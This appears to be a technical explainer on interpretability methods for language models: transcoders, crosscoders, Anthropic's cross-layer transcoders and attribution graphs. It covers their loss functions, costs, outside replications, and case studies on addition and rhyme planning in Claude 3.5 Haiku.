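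Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether the links were informative by trying to work out what randomly chosen features in GPT2-small respond to without reading the texts that activate them. For one feature, they traced a circuit back to earlier features for semicolons, opening brackets, surnames and years. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations, then confirmed this by reading the texts, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The test was not completely blind, because features in the first layer often correspond to single tokens, so knowing which ones are active reveals much of the text. In most of their case studies, they therefore barred themselves from using that information.

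They also re-examined a circuit that other researchers had studied neuron by neuron. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT2-small predicts a number above 37. The transcoder circuit matched the earlier finding that MLP block 10 was important. It also suggested how the block might work, with features that respond to years in a certain range and promote the years that follow. A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, while doing the same with neurons took many more. However, even the full transcoder performed worse than the original model, and adding the 24th feature on their list made the results sharply worse.

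Ge and colleagues, at Fudan University, also worked on GPT-2 Small. They combined transcoders for the MLP blocks with SAEs for the embeddings and attention outputs. One of their circuits explains a feature active inside square brackets. A feature for opening brackets raises its activation, and a feature for closing brackets lowers it, both mainly through one attention head. Just after a nested pair of brackets closes, the opening-bracket feature contributes 314% of the final activation, and other inputs cancel the excess.

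They also traced why attention heads attended to particular positions. When GPT-2 Small completes "Web" with "M" because "WebM" appeared earlier, a feature for "Web" at the current position matches a feature for "the previous token was Web" at the earlier position. This is a feature-level description of the induction mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. On another well-studied task, working out who receives an object in a sentence about two people, their circuits largely agreed with earlier ones made of attention heads and added some detail.

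### From Anthropic and back again

The method Anthropic eventually adopted came from these outside groups, although Anthropic had suggested the basic idea itself. Its January 2024 updates briefly described experiments with networks that predict an MLP block's output from its input. The networks produced interpretable features. The team couldn't say whether these were better than SAE features, but noted that the networks would make circuits much easier to analyse. Dunefsky and colleagues credit this note, along with a 2023 proposal by Li and colleagues for "MLP stretchers", and say that a conversation with Joshua Batson, who co-wrote the note, inspired them to investigate transcoders.

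Neither proposal had explored the idea in detail. Researchers outside Anthropic compared transcoders with SAEs, worked out how to build circuits from transcoders and published examples. In Anthropic's 2025 paper, Ameisen and colleagues say the core logic of their graphs is essentially the same as in Dunefsky and colleagues' paper, which they name, along with Ge and colleagues' paper, as the most similar earlier work. They prefer transcoders for the same reason, writing that SAEs "decompose representations rather than computations".

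By January 2025 there was also stronger evidence about the quality of the features. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, compared the two methods on four models of up to two billion parameters. They trained SAEs to reconstruct MLP outputs, and transcoders to predict the same outputs from the inputs. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a matrix multiplication, W*x*, to the prediction. The matrix captures the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, leaving the sparse features to represent the rest.

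They scored about 500 features from each network automatically. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read 40 examples of text that activated a feature, wrote a description, and then used the description to judge new examples. In one version of the test, called fuzzing, it judged whether the highlighted tokens in a text activate the feature. The table gives fuzzing scores for networks with 32 active features per token, and the increase in the studied model's prediction loss when each network's output replaces the real MLP output.

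| Model | Fuzzing score, SAE | Fuzzing score, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders did better on both measures in every model. On Pythia 160M, ordinary transcoders had a fuzzing score of 85.4%, almost as high as skip transcoders, but they increased the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did. With 64 active features, they increased it by 1.46%, compared with 0.79% for the SAE. The improvement in clarity therefore seems to come from predicting the block's output, and the improvement in accuracy from the added matrix. That matrix is a part of the computation that nobody has interpreted, and Paulo and colleagues left its analysis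 for future work.

On two other tests, transcoders were about as good as SAEs at preserving information that a simple classifier could use, such as the language of a text, and about as prone to feature absorption. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a feature for words starting with L may stay inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. Paulo and colleagues expected this result, since a transcoder changes what the network predicts but not how it learns features.

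"Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability" (January 2025) recommended that researchers switch from SAEs on MLP outputs to transcoders. Its experiments support this for anyone who wants clearer features, but they did not include circuit tracing or SAEs on the residual stream, where Anthropic had placed its SAEs in Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Crosscoders and features that span layers

A single-layer transcoder doesn't solve cross-layer superposition, because it finds only the part of a feature that its own layer writes. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues argue in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) that it is natural for features to be split across layers. Every block adds to the same residual stream, so two neighbouring layers can work almost in parallel, and a model that has more layers than a computation needs steps can spread one step over several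 layers.

SAEs on the residual stream have a different problem. They learn the same feature repeatedly. A feature that appears at layer 5 may still be in the stream at layer 20, and an SAE at each layer will learn its own copy. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic give a hypothetical example with five consecutive layers. Features 1 and 2 are present throughout, and the model combines them into feature 3, which is present from the third layer on. Separate SAEs would find features 1 and 2 five times each and feature 3 three times, or 13 features in total. Most links in the resulting circuit would only show that a feature persists into the next layer. An ideal description would have three features and two links.

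Their crosscoder is a sparse network that handles many layers together. In its basic form, it reads the activation vectors *x*(*l*) from every layer *l*, computes one activation for each feature, and uses it to reconstruct all the layers. Each feature has a separate encoder direction *e*ᵢ(*l*) and decoder direction *d*ᵢ(*l*) for each layer:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(sum over *l* of *e*ᵢ(*l*) · *x*(*l*) + *b*ᵢ)

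loss = sum over *l* of ‖*x*(*l*) − *x̂*(*l*)‖² + λ × sum over *i* of *f*ᵢ × (sum over *l* of ‖*d*ᵢ(*l*)‖)

The penalty adds up the lengths of a feature's decoder directions over all layers. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of 18 layers therefore has the same penalty as 18 equally active features that each write a vector of length 1 to a single layer. Because sharing a feature between layers doesn't reduce the penalty, the crosscoder's loss is comparable with the combined loss of 18 SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues also considered treating the 18 directions as one long vector. Its length would be √18, or about 4.2, instead of 18, so sharing a feature would greatly reduce the penalty.

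Anthropic researchers trained crosscoders on an 18-layer model and compared them with sets of 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoders had a substantially lower loss, which is evidence that much of what separate SAEs learn is duplicated. But with the same amount of computation, the SAEs had a lower loss, and with large amounts of computation the crosscoders were about half as efficient. Each crosscoder feature needs directions for all 18 layers, so it takes about 18 times as much computation as an SAE feature.

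Crosscoders did far better by another measure, the number of active features needed to describe the whole model at once. A feature present in every layer counts once in a crosscoder and 18 times in a set of SAEs. This measure matters most for circuits, because it determines how many nodes a person must read. Lindsey and colleagues presented all these results as preliminary, and their evidence that crosscoder features are as interpretable as SAE features was anecdotal.

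Crosscoders also let a feature's direction change from layer to layer. Yun and colleagues had earlier fitted a single dictionary to all layers, so each feature had to keep the same direction throughout the model. A crosscoder treats directions in different layers as the same feature if they are active on the same inputs. Lindsey and colleagues found that most features' directions did change substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. Most features were also strongest at one layer and faded gradually on either side. This could be a sign of cross-layer superposition, or it could mean that one layer creates a feature and later layers amplify it.

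Crosscoders can also compare two models. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the same model before fine-tuning, the training that turns a model into an assistant. Between four and five thousand features seemed to belong to each model alone, but most of these were not immediately interpretable. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a later note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that features exclusive to one model tend to be active unusually often and to mix several meanings. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* traces part of the problem to the sparsity penalty, which can make a concept appear unique to the fine-tuned model when both models have it.

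### Causal crosscoders

The basic crosscoder is poorly suited to tracing circuits because it is acausal. Its features read from every layer, so information from layer 15 can help activate a feature that the crosscoder uses to reconstruct layer 3, even though the model itself passes nothing from layer 15 back to layer 3.

Lindsey and colleagues also trained a weakly causal version, in which each feature reads from one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. With the same compute, it did slightly better than the acausal crosscoder and slightly worse than separate SAEs. It needed three to four times as many features as the acausal version to perform equally well. They thought faster code for sparse calculations might make it more efficient than SAEs.

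In preliminary experiments, they replaced the target as well. Each feature in this strictly causal version reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. They called it a cross-layer transcoder because it combines the transcoder's target with the crosscoder's ability to cover many layers. It cannot represent what attention blocks compute. One solution they were considering was to hold the attention patterns fixed for each prompt, as Dunefsky and colleagues had done.

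In a circuit made of such features, a feature that reads from layer 1 can link directly to one that reads from layer 10, without a chain of copies in between, so the circuit can be much shallower than the model. But Lindsey and colleagues warned that the causal links in such a circuit probably differ from those in the model, where the information may pass through several layers that each alter it. They saw each move, from neurons to SAE and transcoder features and then to crosscoders, as a step away from the literal model. They thought the simpler picture would plausibly be worth the loss of faithfulness, but how to check these circuits against the original model was still an open question.

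## The cross-layer transcoder and the replacement model (March 2025)

Five months after its crosscoder note, Anthropic built a full method on the strictly causal version of the crosscoder, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They then replaced each model's MLP blocks with the CLT's predictions. They used the resulting "replacement model", which does its MLP computation with features instead of neurons, as a stand-in for the original.

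### How a CLT works

A CLT has a set of features at every layer. Feature *i* at layer *k* reads the vector *x*(*k*) that enters the layer's MLP block and computes its activation using an encoder direction *e*ᵢ:

*f*ᵢ = JumpReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x*(*k*))

JumpReLU returns zero if its input is below a threshold and otherwise returns the input unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, it turns 0.4 into 0 and leaves 0.6 as it is. An ordinary ReLU with an offset of −0.5 would also turn 0.4 into 0, but it would reduce 0.6 to 0.1. JumpReLU can therefore remove weak readings, which are often accidental effects of superposition, without weakening strong ones.

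Each feature has a separate decoder direction *d*ᵢ(*l*) for its own layer and for every later layer *l*. The CLT's prediction for an MLP block adds up everything that features at that layer and earlier ones write to it:

*ŷ*(*l*) = sum over all features *i* at layers 1 to *l* of *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ(*l*)

The 18-layer model has no MLP block in its first layer, so its CLT covers 17 layers. A feature in the first of these has 17 decoder directions, and a feature in the last has one. Ameisen and colleagues found that some trained features write mainly to one or a few layers, some write strongly through the last layer, and most are somewhere in between.

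CLT features write to many layers partly because the residual stream grows as it passes through the model. Each block rescales the stream before reading it, so old information fades unless later layers amplify it. A single CLT feature can account for all of this amplification, while single-layer transcoders need a new feature at each layer that amplifies the information.

All the features train together, because the prediction for layer 10 depends on features from every layer up to 10. The first part of the loss is the squared error between the CLT's predictions and the true MLP outputs *y*(*l*), added up over layers:

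reconstruction loss = sum over *l* of ‖*y*(*l*) − *ŷ*(*l*)‖²

The second part is the sparsity penalty:

sparsity loss = λ × sum over *i* of tanh(*c* × ‖*d*ᵢ‖ × *f*ᵢ)

*c* is a constant, and ‖*d*ᵢ‖ is the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. The tanh function rises steeply from 0 and levels off at 1, so an inactive feature adds nothing to the penalty and a clearly active one adds about λ, however strongly it activates.

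This almost eliminates shrinkage. In the earlier SAE example, with λ at 0.2, the penalty reduced an activation from its true value of 1 to 0.9. With the tanh penalty and *c* at 4, the best activation is above 0.999. But the incentive to merge concepts remains, since a single "French law" feature still incurs about half the penalty of separate features for French and law.

The main crosscoder penalty of 2024 added up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors across layers, so sharing a feature between layers did not reduce the penalty. The CLT penalty instead uses the length of those vectors joined into one, and tanh caps the result. If a model writes the same information to 16 layers, 16 separate features incur a penalty of about 16λ, while one shared feature incurs about λ.

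The new penalty thus strongly favors a CLT that represents repeated work with one feature, which makes circuits shorter. It may also favor a CLT that predicts a late layer directly from an early feature when the model itself takes intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this problem.

### The replacement model

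To run the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues leave the attention blocks unchanged. When the residual stream reaches each layer's MLP block, they compute the activations of that layer's CLT features. They then replace the block's output with the CLT's prediction, which includes contributions from earlier layers.

During training, the CLT reads the original model's residual stream. In the replacement model, it reads a stream that its own earlier predictions have altered. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls these two conditions clean-input and error-propagating. The results differ because the CLT doesn't reproduce each MLP block's computation exactly. In the replacement model, errors in one layer therefore cause further errors in the next.

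Suppose a feature at layer 6 has a threshold of 0.9, and its input in the original model is 1. If errors in the first five layers reduce this input to 0.88, the feature doesn't activate. A 12% error in its input thus causes a 100% error in its output to layer 6 and beyond. Later features then read a stream that is even less like their training data, and attention heads may attend to different positions. A CLT is partly protected from this because some of its prediction for layer 15 comes from features at layer 1, which read the stream before any errors have built up.

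Ameisen and colleagues measured the overall damage by checking how often the replacement model and the original gave the same most likely next token. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the two models agreed on 50% of prompts. The prompts were a random sample from an open dataset, restricted to cases where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

Because of this restriction, the 50% figure does not estimate agreement on ordinary text. Removing the most confident predictions makes the test harder, because even a badly damaged model would probably get many of those right. Removing the incorrect predictions probably makes it easier, because a model is often unsure when it is wrong, and small errors can then change its top choice. The figure also applies only to the small research model, not to Haiku.

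Fifty percent is still far better than chance with every MLP block replaced at once. But on the other half of the prompts, the replacement model gives a different answer, so its features can't fully explain the original model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt instead of analysing the replacement model directly. The local model keeps the attention patterns and normalization factors (the amounts by which the model rescales the stream) from the original run. It also adds an error term to each MLP output to make up the difference between the true output and the CLT's prediction.

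The local replacement model always gives exactly the same output as the original model on its prompt. This is true by construction, even for a very poor CLT, so it is not evidence that the CLT has found the right mechanisms. The 50% figure better indicates how much the features can do without the error terms.

### Accuracy and interpretability

The smallest CLTs had 300,000 features in total across all layers. The table gives the results for the largest.

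| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalized reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |

If these errors are squared errors divided by the variance of the MLP outputs, as is usual, the percentages understate how far the reconstructions are from the outputs. At an error of 11.5%, the difference between the two is typically about a third as large (√0.115 ≈ 0.34) as the output's deviation from its average. For Haiku, it is almost half as large.

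Larger CLTs had lower error on both models. On the 18-layer model, the number of active features stayed roughly the same as size increased. On Haiku, it fell, but only because Ameisen and colleagues raised λ for larger CLTs. They aimed for a number in the low hundreds because early trials suggested that this gave interpretable graphs. As with SAEs, the researchers balanced accuracy and sparsity according to what they found useful.

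The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs used up to 300 active features per token to reconstruct the residual stream at one layer. The Haiku CLT uses 235 to cover all of the model's MLP blocks. These counts don't measure relative quality, because the two methods reconstruct different things in different models, but they show how much more of a model a person can now describe with a similar number of features. Anthropic trained the Haiku CLT partly on fine-tuning data, but did not train the Sonnet SAEs on any chat conversations.

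Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with two simpler options. One was a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs), with a single-layer transcoder for each MLP block. The other used the model's own neurons but set activations below a threshold to zero. They included the second because a neuron's strongest activations often have a clear meaning even when its weaker ones don't. Raising the threshold could make neurons look about as interpretable as features in automated tests, but it damaged the model's predictions much more than a transcoder did.

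CLTs had lower reconstruction error than PLTs at a given sparsity and did better on two interpretability scores based on a language model's judgements. Both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons at any threshold. So the main finding from the SAE work, that learned features are clearer units than neurons, also holds for features that predict computation.

The scores are less useful for judging whether a feature's label is precise. Ameisen and colleagues could check this for addition by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and seeing exactly when a feature activates. They found that they had mislabelled several features from text examples alone. They had taken one feature to represent sums that end in 5, when it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expected such mistakes to be worse for features with less clear-cut subjects, such as the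 many related to refusing requests.

Larger CLTs also had more specific features, which is the same feature splitting seen in SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, and the features became less general as the CLT grew. To deal with the splitting, they grouped similar features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

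### The cost of writing to every layer

A PLT feature has one decoder direction, while a CLT feature in a model with *L* layers has between 1 and *L*, with an average of (*L* + 1)/2. A CLT therefore has (*L* + 1)/2 times as many decoder parameters as a PLT with the same number of features. For the research model, which has 17 MLP blocks, that is nine times as many.

Ameisen and colleagues estimated how many hours an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, would need to train CLTs on two of Google's open Gemma 2 models.

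| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

On a server with eight H100s, the first run would take about a day and the second about 20 days. The second model is only 4.5 times larger, but its run takes 18 times as much compute because it trains more features on more tokens, and each feature writes longer vectors to more layers.

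CLTs also need far fewer features than PLTs to reach the same performance, which offsets the extra computation each feature requires. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same amount of training computation, CLTs did better than PLTs on some metrics and about equally well on others. This was a better result than in the 2024 experiments, where crosscoders did worse than separate SAEs that used the same amount of computation, although the baselines were different.

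The advantage was modest enough that Ameisen and colleagues didn't insist on CLTs. They expected that other groups could find interesting results with PLTs, and that even graphs of raw neurons would give useful insights.

### Which choices the team expected to last

Ameisen and colleagues listed four choices that they believed were robust. One was the move from SAEs to transcoders, which decompose computations instead of representations. The others were using learned features instead of neurons, cross-layer instead of per-layer transcoders, and links that are linear once attention is frozen. They thought successful future methods would either make the same choices or solve the same problems in other ways.

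The researchers described other choices, including the training loss, as matters of convenience or first steps. They wanted a replacement model that uses the same mechanisms as the original and has few, interpretable links between features, but the loss directly rewards only accurate MLP outputs and few active features.

The team expected better methods, which might be gradual improvements to CLTs or "a radically different decomposition approach" that would "best this method at scale". The team was thus more committed to the problems that a good unit of analysis has to solve than to the CLT feature itself.

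A later paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, reports that VPD, which decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations, balanced accuracy and sparsity better than either CLTs or PLTs trained on reconstruction error. The paper acknowledges that part of the advantage may come from training VPD on the model's final output.

### Training CLTs outside Anthropic

Anthropic published its formulas and training advice but not its training code or CLTs, so other groups had to train their own. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained CLTs on GPT-2 Small and tested them on the later-year task that Dunefsky and colleagues had used for transcoders.

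Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *The Circuits Research Landscape*. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind produced the report jointly, so it was only partly independent. They trained CLTs and PLTs with about the same number of parameters on GPT-2, so the CLTs had only a quarter as many features. They compared the two by replacement score, which measures how much of a model's output a graph can trace back to the prompt through features rather than error terms. CLTs generally did better, but PLTs were "not dramatically worse".

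In the joint experiments, JumpReLU gave the best CLTs but needed careful tuning. The simpler TopK rule, which keeps only the *k* strongest features, was a good alternative. Ameisen and colleagues had found that training was significantly worse unless they shuffled the data token by token. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that the final results were almost as good without shuffling, though training was less stable. Avoiding full shuffling saves storage, because it requires storing the activations first, and the activations for a billion tokens from a one-billion-parameter Llama model take up more than 130 terabytes.

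Skip transcoders, which Paulo and colleagues had recommended in January 2025, were less successful here. On GPT-2, they had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs but no better replacement scores, so a method can predict MLP outputs more accurately without producing more complete circuits. On a Llama model with about a billion parameters, they did somewhat better than PLTs but worse than CLTs.

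Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training and analysing CLTs. They applied it to two small models, using one server with eight H100s.

| | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Features per layer | 24,576 | 65,536 |
| Training tokens | 209 million | 307 million |
| Training time | 5 h 4 min | 17 h 35 min |
| Variance explained | 75% | 75% |
| Mean active features | 10 | 22.5 |

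These CLTs leave about 25% of the variance unexplained, which is more than Anthropic's largest CLTs do, if the two groups' measures are equivalent. They are also much smaller, were trained on less than a tenth as much data, and have fewer active features. On GPT-2, the explained variance peaked early in training and then fell as the sparsity penalty increased, so part of the remaining error is due to the high sparsity. Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and conclude that their library reproduces the behaviour of earlier, closed-source CLTs.

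An academic group can therefore train a usable CLT for a small model in less than a day, but the size of CLTs makes it difficult to train them for much larger models. The Llama CLT has about 18 billion parameters by the formula in *CLT-Forge*, more than ten times as many as the model it describes. The parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers and the square of the residual stream's width.

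Draye and colleagues compressed the stored activations for the Llama run from about 20 terabytes to 4. They also saved computation by calculating the outputs of only the active features once few enough were active, an optimization that Ameisen and colleagues had suggested but not implemented. Even so, they write that CLTs "remain expensive to train and analyze".

Two attempts to train directly for better circuits failed. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues fine-tuned skip transcoders on GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The gap, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues tried optimizing the replacement score itself and got unstable, noisy results, so they went back to training on reconstruction error.

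## Attribution graphs and the later addition of attention (March to July 2025)

A cross-layer transcoder gives researchers a list of active features for each token of a prompt, but the list doesn't show how the model got from the prompt to its answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore connect the features in an attribution graph, which records how strongly each feature affects the others and the output on that prompt. Their first graphs didn't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. In July 2025, the team returned to sparse autoencoders to add this explanation.

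### From a prompt to a graph

The researchers build each graph from the local replacement model. Because this model freezes attention and normalization, its only remaining nonlinear steps are the features' activation thresholds. Ameisen and colleagues can therefore treat the whole computation as one large neural network spanning the prompt, with the tokens as inputs, the active features at all positions as neurons, and the error terms as constant offsets. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but may diverge elsewhere, because the local model may respond differently from the original once a researcher changes something.

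A graph contains four types of node.

| Node | What it represents | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | One token of the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature | One CLT feature active at one position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | The part of one MLP output that the CLT fails to predict | No | Yes |
| Output | One candidate for the next token | Yes | No |

The researchers include enough output nodes, up to ten, to cover 95% of the model's probability. Fewer than three were enough in the cases they studied.

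The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* has this strength:

edge(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s* → *t*)

Here *a*ₛ is the activation of the source. The second term, *w*, is called a virtual weight because no single weight in the original model corresponds to it. It adds up every linear route from the source to the target:

*w*(*s* → *t*) = sum over *l* of *e*ₜ · J(*l*) *d*ₛ(*l*)

The sum runs over the layers *l* that the source writes to before the target reads the residual stream. As before, *d*ₛ(*l*) is the direction the source writes at layer *l*, and *e*ₜ is the direction the target responds to. The matrix J(*l*) describes how a vector changes on its way to the target. A route that stays in the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, apart from the frozen rescaling. A route through an attention head multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and by the frozen share of attention.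 No route goes through an MLP block, because the features replace those blocks.

If the two features are at the same position and no attention head is involved, the virtual weight is essentially the dot product that Dunefsky and colleagues used for transcoders in 2024, summed over several layers. For embedding and error nodes, the node's vector replaces the feature's activation and output direction.

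An invented example shows how the edges add up. Feature C receives input from two other features and an error node.

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Feature B | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

The total, 3.0, is C's preactivation, its value before the threshold is applied. If the threshold is lower than this, C's activation is also 3.0. Suppose C feeds an output node with a weight of 1.0, and A feeds the same output directly with a weight of 0.5. The edges to the output are then 3.0 from C and 1.0 from A. The graph accounts exactly for C's value and for the output, but it can't explain the 0.5 from the error node.

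### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each one influences the output, directly and indirectly. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total entering the same node, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1.

In the example, the absolute inputs to C add up to 4.0, of which A supplies 3.0, or 0.75. The inputs to the output also add up to 4.0, with 0.75 from C and 0.25 from A. A's influence is the sum over its two paths:

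0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.8125

C's influence is 0.75, and B and the error node have about 0.09 each. For a full graph, the researchers put the normalized edges in a matrix N and calculate N + N² + N³ and so on, where each power covers paths of one length. The sum equals (I − N)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix, so one calculation covers all the paths.

These numbers rank the nodes but don't predict the effect of removing one. A's influence is only 0.81, but without A the inputs to C would add up to zero, C would switch off, and the whole output of 4.0 would disappear. Taking absolute values also hides cancellation. Inputs of 5 and −5 have no net effect on a feature, yet both would look important.

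Pruning then takes place in two steps. The researchers keep the most influential nodes, up to about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. They chose both thresholds by hand. For one prompt, in which the 18-layer model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group", different node thresholds gave these results:

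| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features and tokens rather than errors, with removed nodes counting as errors. Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read but leaves nearly a third of that input unexplained.

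Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers also group nodes by hand into "supernodes". In another acronym example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features feed the same later features, so the researchers group them into one supernode.

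They tried to automate the grouping by clustering similar features, but no automatic method could produce all the groups they needed, so choosing the groups requires judgement. In a graph for the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball, the supernode for Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. The simplified diagrams also omit features that the researchers considered necessary but boring, such as those that recognize a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain.

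### Addition and rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To test a graph, researchers change features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They alter what the features write up to a certain layer, then let the remaining layers run normally, except that attention stays frozen. They usually reverse a feature's activation instead of setting it to zero, which often has too little effect, they suspect because the features capture only part of the real mechanism.

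Some of these tests are easy to pass. If A feeds C directly, suppressing A will almost always reduce C, because the edge and the test measure the same linear effect. Effects on the output and on the features that C feeds are more informative. The researchers also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output, so the tests are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

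One case study traces how Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph contains separate paths that work at different levels of precision. In the path for the last digits, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "_6 + _9" feature, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer, using features for numbers near 30 or 59, and lead to a feature for sums near 92. Together, the paths activate a feature for sums ending in 95.

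Ameisen and colleagues call features like "_6 + _9" lookup table features, and argue that the model needs them as an intermediate step. Suppose one feature could detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. It would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its preactivation is the sum of a contribution from each number, so its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two values are above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be too, so the feature would also activate for a sum of 4 or 6.

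The researchers suppressed several groups of features to test the graph.

| Suppressed features | Effect |
|---|---|
| Numbers ending in 6 | Last-digit path weakens, and Haiku answers 98 |
| Numbers ending in 9 | Last-digit path weakens, and Haiku answers 91 |
| Numbers near 30 or near 59 | Size path weakens, while the last-digit path stays intact |
| "_6 + _9" | Predictions spread over a range of about 5 |
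| Sums ending in 95 | Predictions spread over a wider range |

The answer 98 makes sense if Haiku kept the original tens digit and added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the exact numbers. There is better evidence that the paths are separate, since the researchers could disrupt either one and leave the other mostly intact.

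Earlier research on neurons and directions had reached similar conclusions. Nikankin and colleagues had described addition in language models as a "bag of heuristics", with some neurons tracking size and others tracking remainders. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found directions that represent a number's size and others that represent its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. The graphs also show how these parts connect. They only partly match Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, which describes numbers as regular waves, because some important features, such as those for numbers starting with 95, don't fit that pattern.

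The graph for 36 + 59 covers only one addition problem, but the part of a virtual weight that runs through the residual stream is the same on every prompt. Using these weights, the researchers found that the "_6 + _9" feature also feeds features for sums such as 15, 25 and 35, and that the feature for sums ending in 5 also receives input from the "_8 + _7" feature. This worked because they looked only at features active on at least ten of the 10,000 addition problems they tested.

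Without such a restriction, superposition creates many strong weights that the model never uses. A feature that promotes the names of games had some of its strongest connections to features for car design and oil refining. To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. The top connections then included billiards, sudoku and bingo. But this measure can rank a connection highly even when its weight is tiny, and it handles inhibition poorly, since a feature that suppresses another is rarely active at the same time. The researchers ultimately want a description that holds on every prompt, and they acknowledge that attribution graphs don't provide one.

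The other case study, on rhyming poetry, comes from the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Haiku writes one token at a time, but it seems to consider possible rhymes before starting a line rather than looking for one when it reaches the end. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it followed with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

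When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line ending in "green", which didn't rhyme. In both cases, the rest of the line changed to suit its new ending. This is good evidence of planning, because a change at the line break affected words several tokens later.

### How much of the computation a graph contains

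A graph that misses most of the computation could still produce an interesting case study, so Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the fraction of nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens, with each node weighted by its influence. The replacement score, which the GPT-2 comparisons also used, counts only whole paths that run from a prompt token to the output through features.

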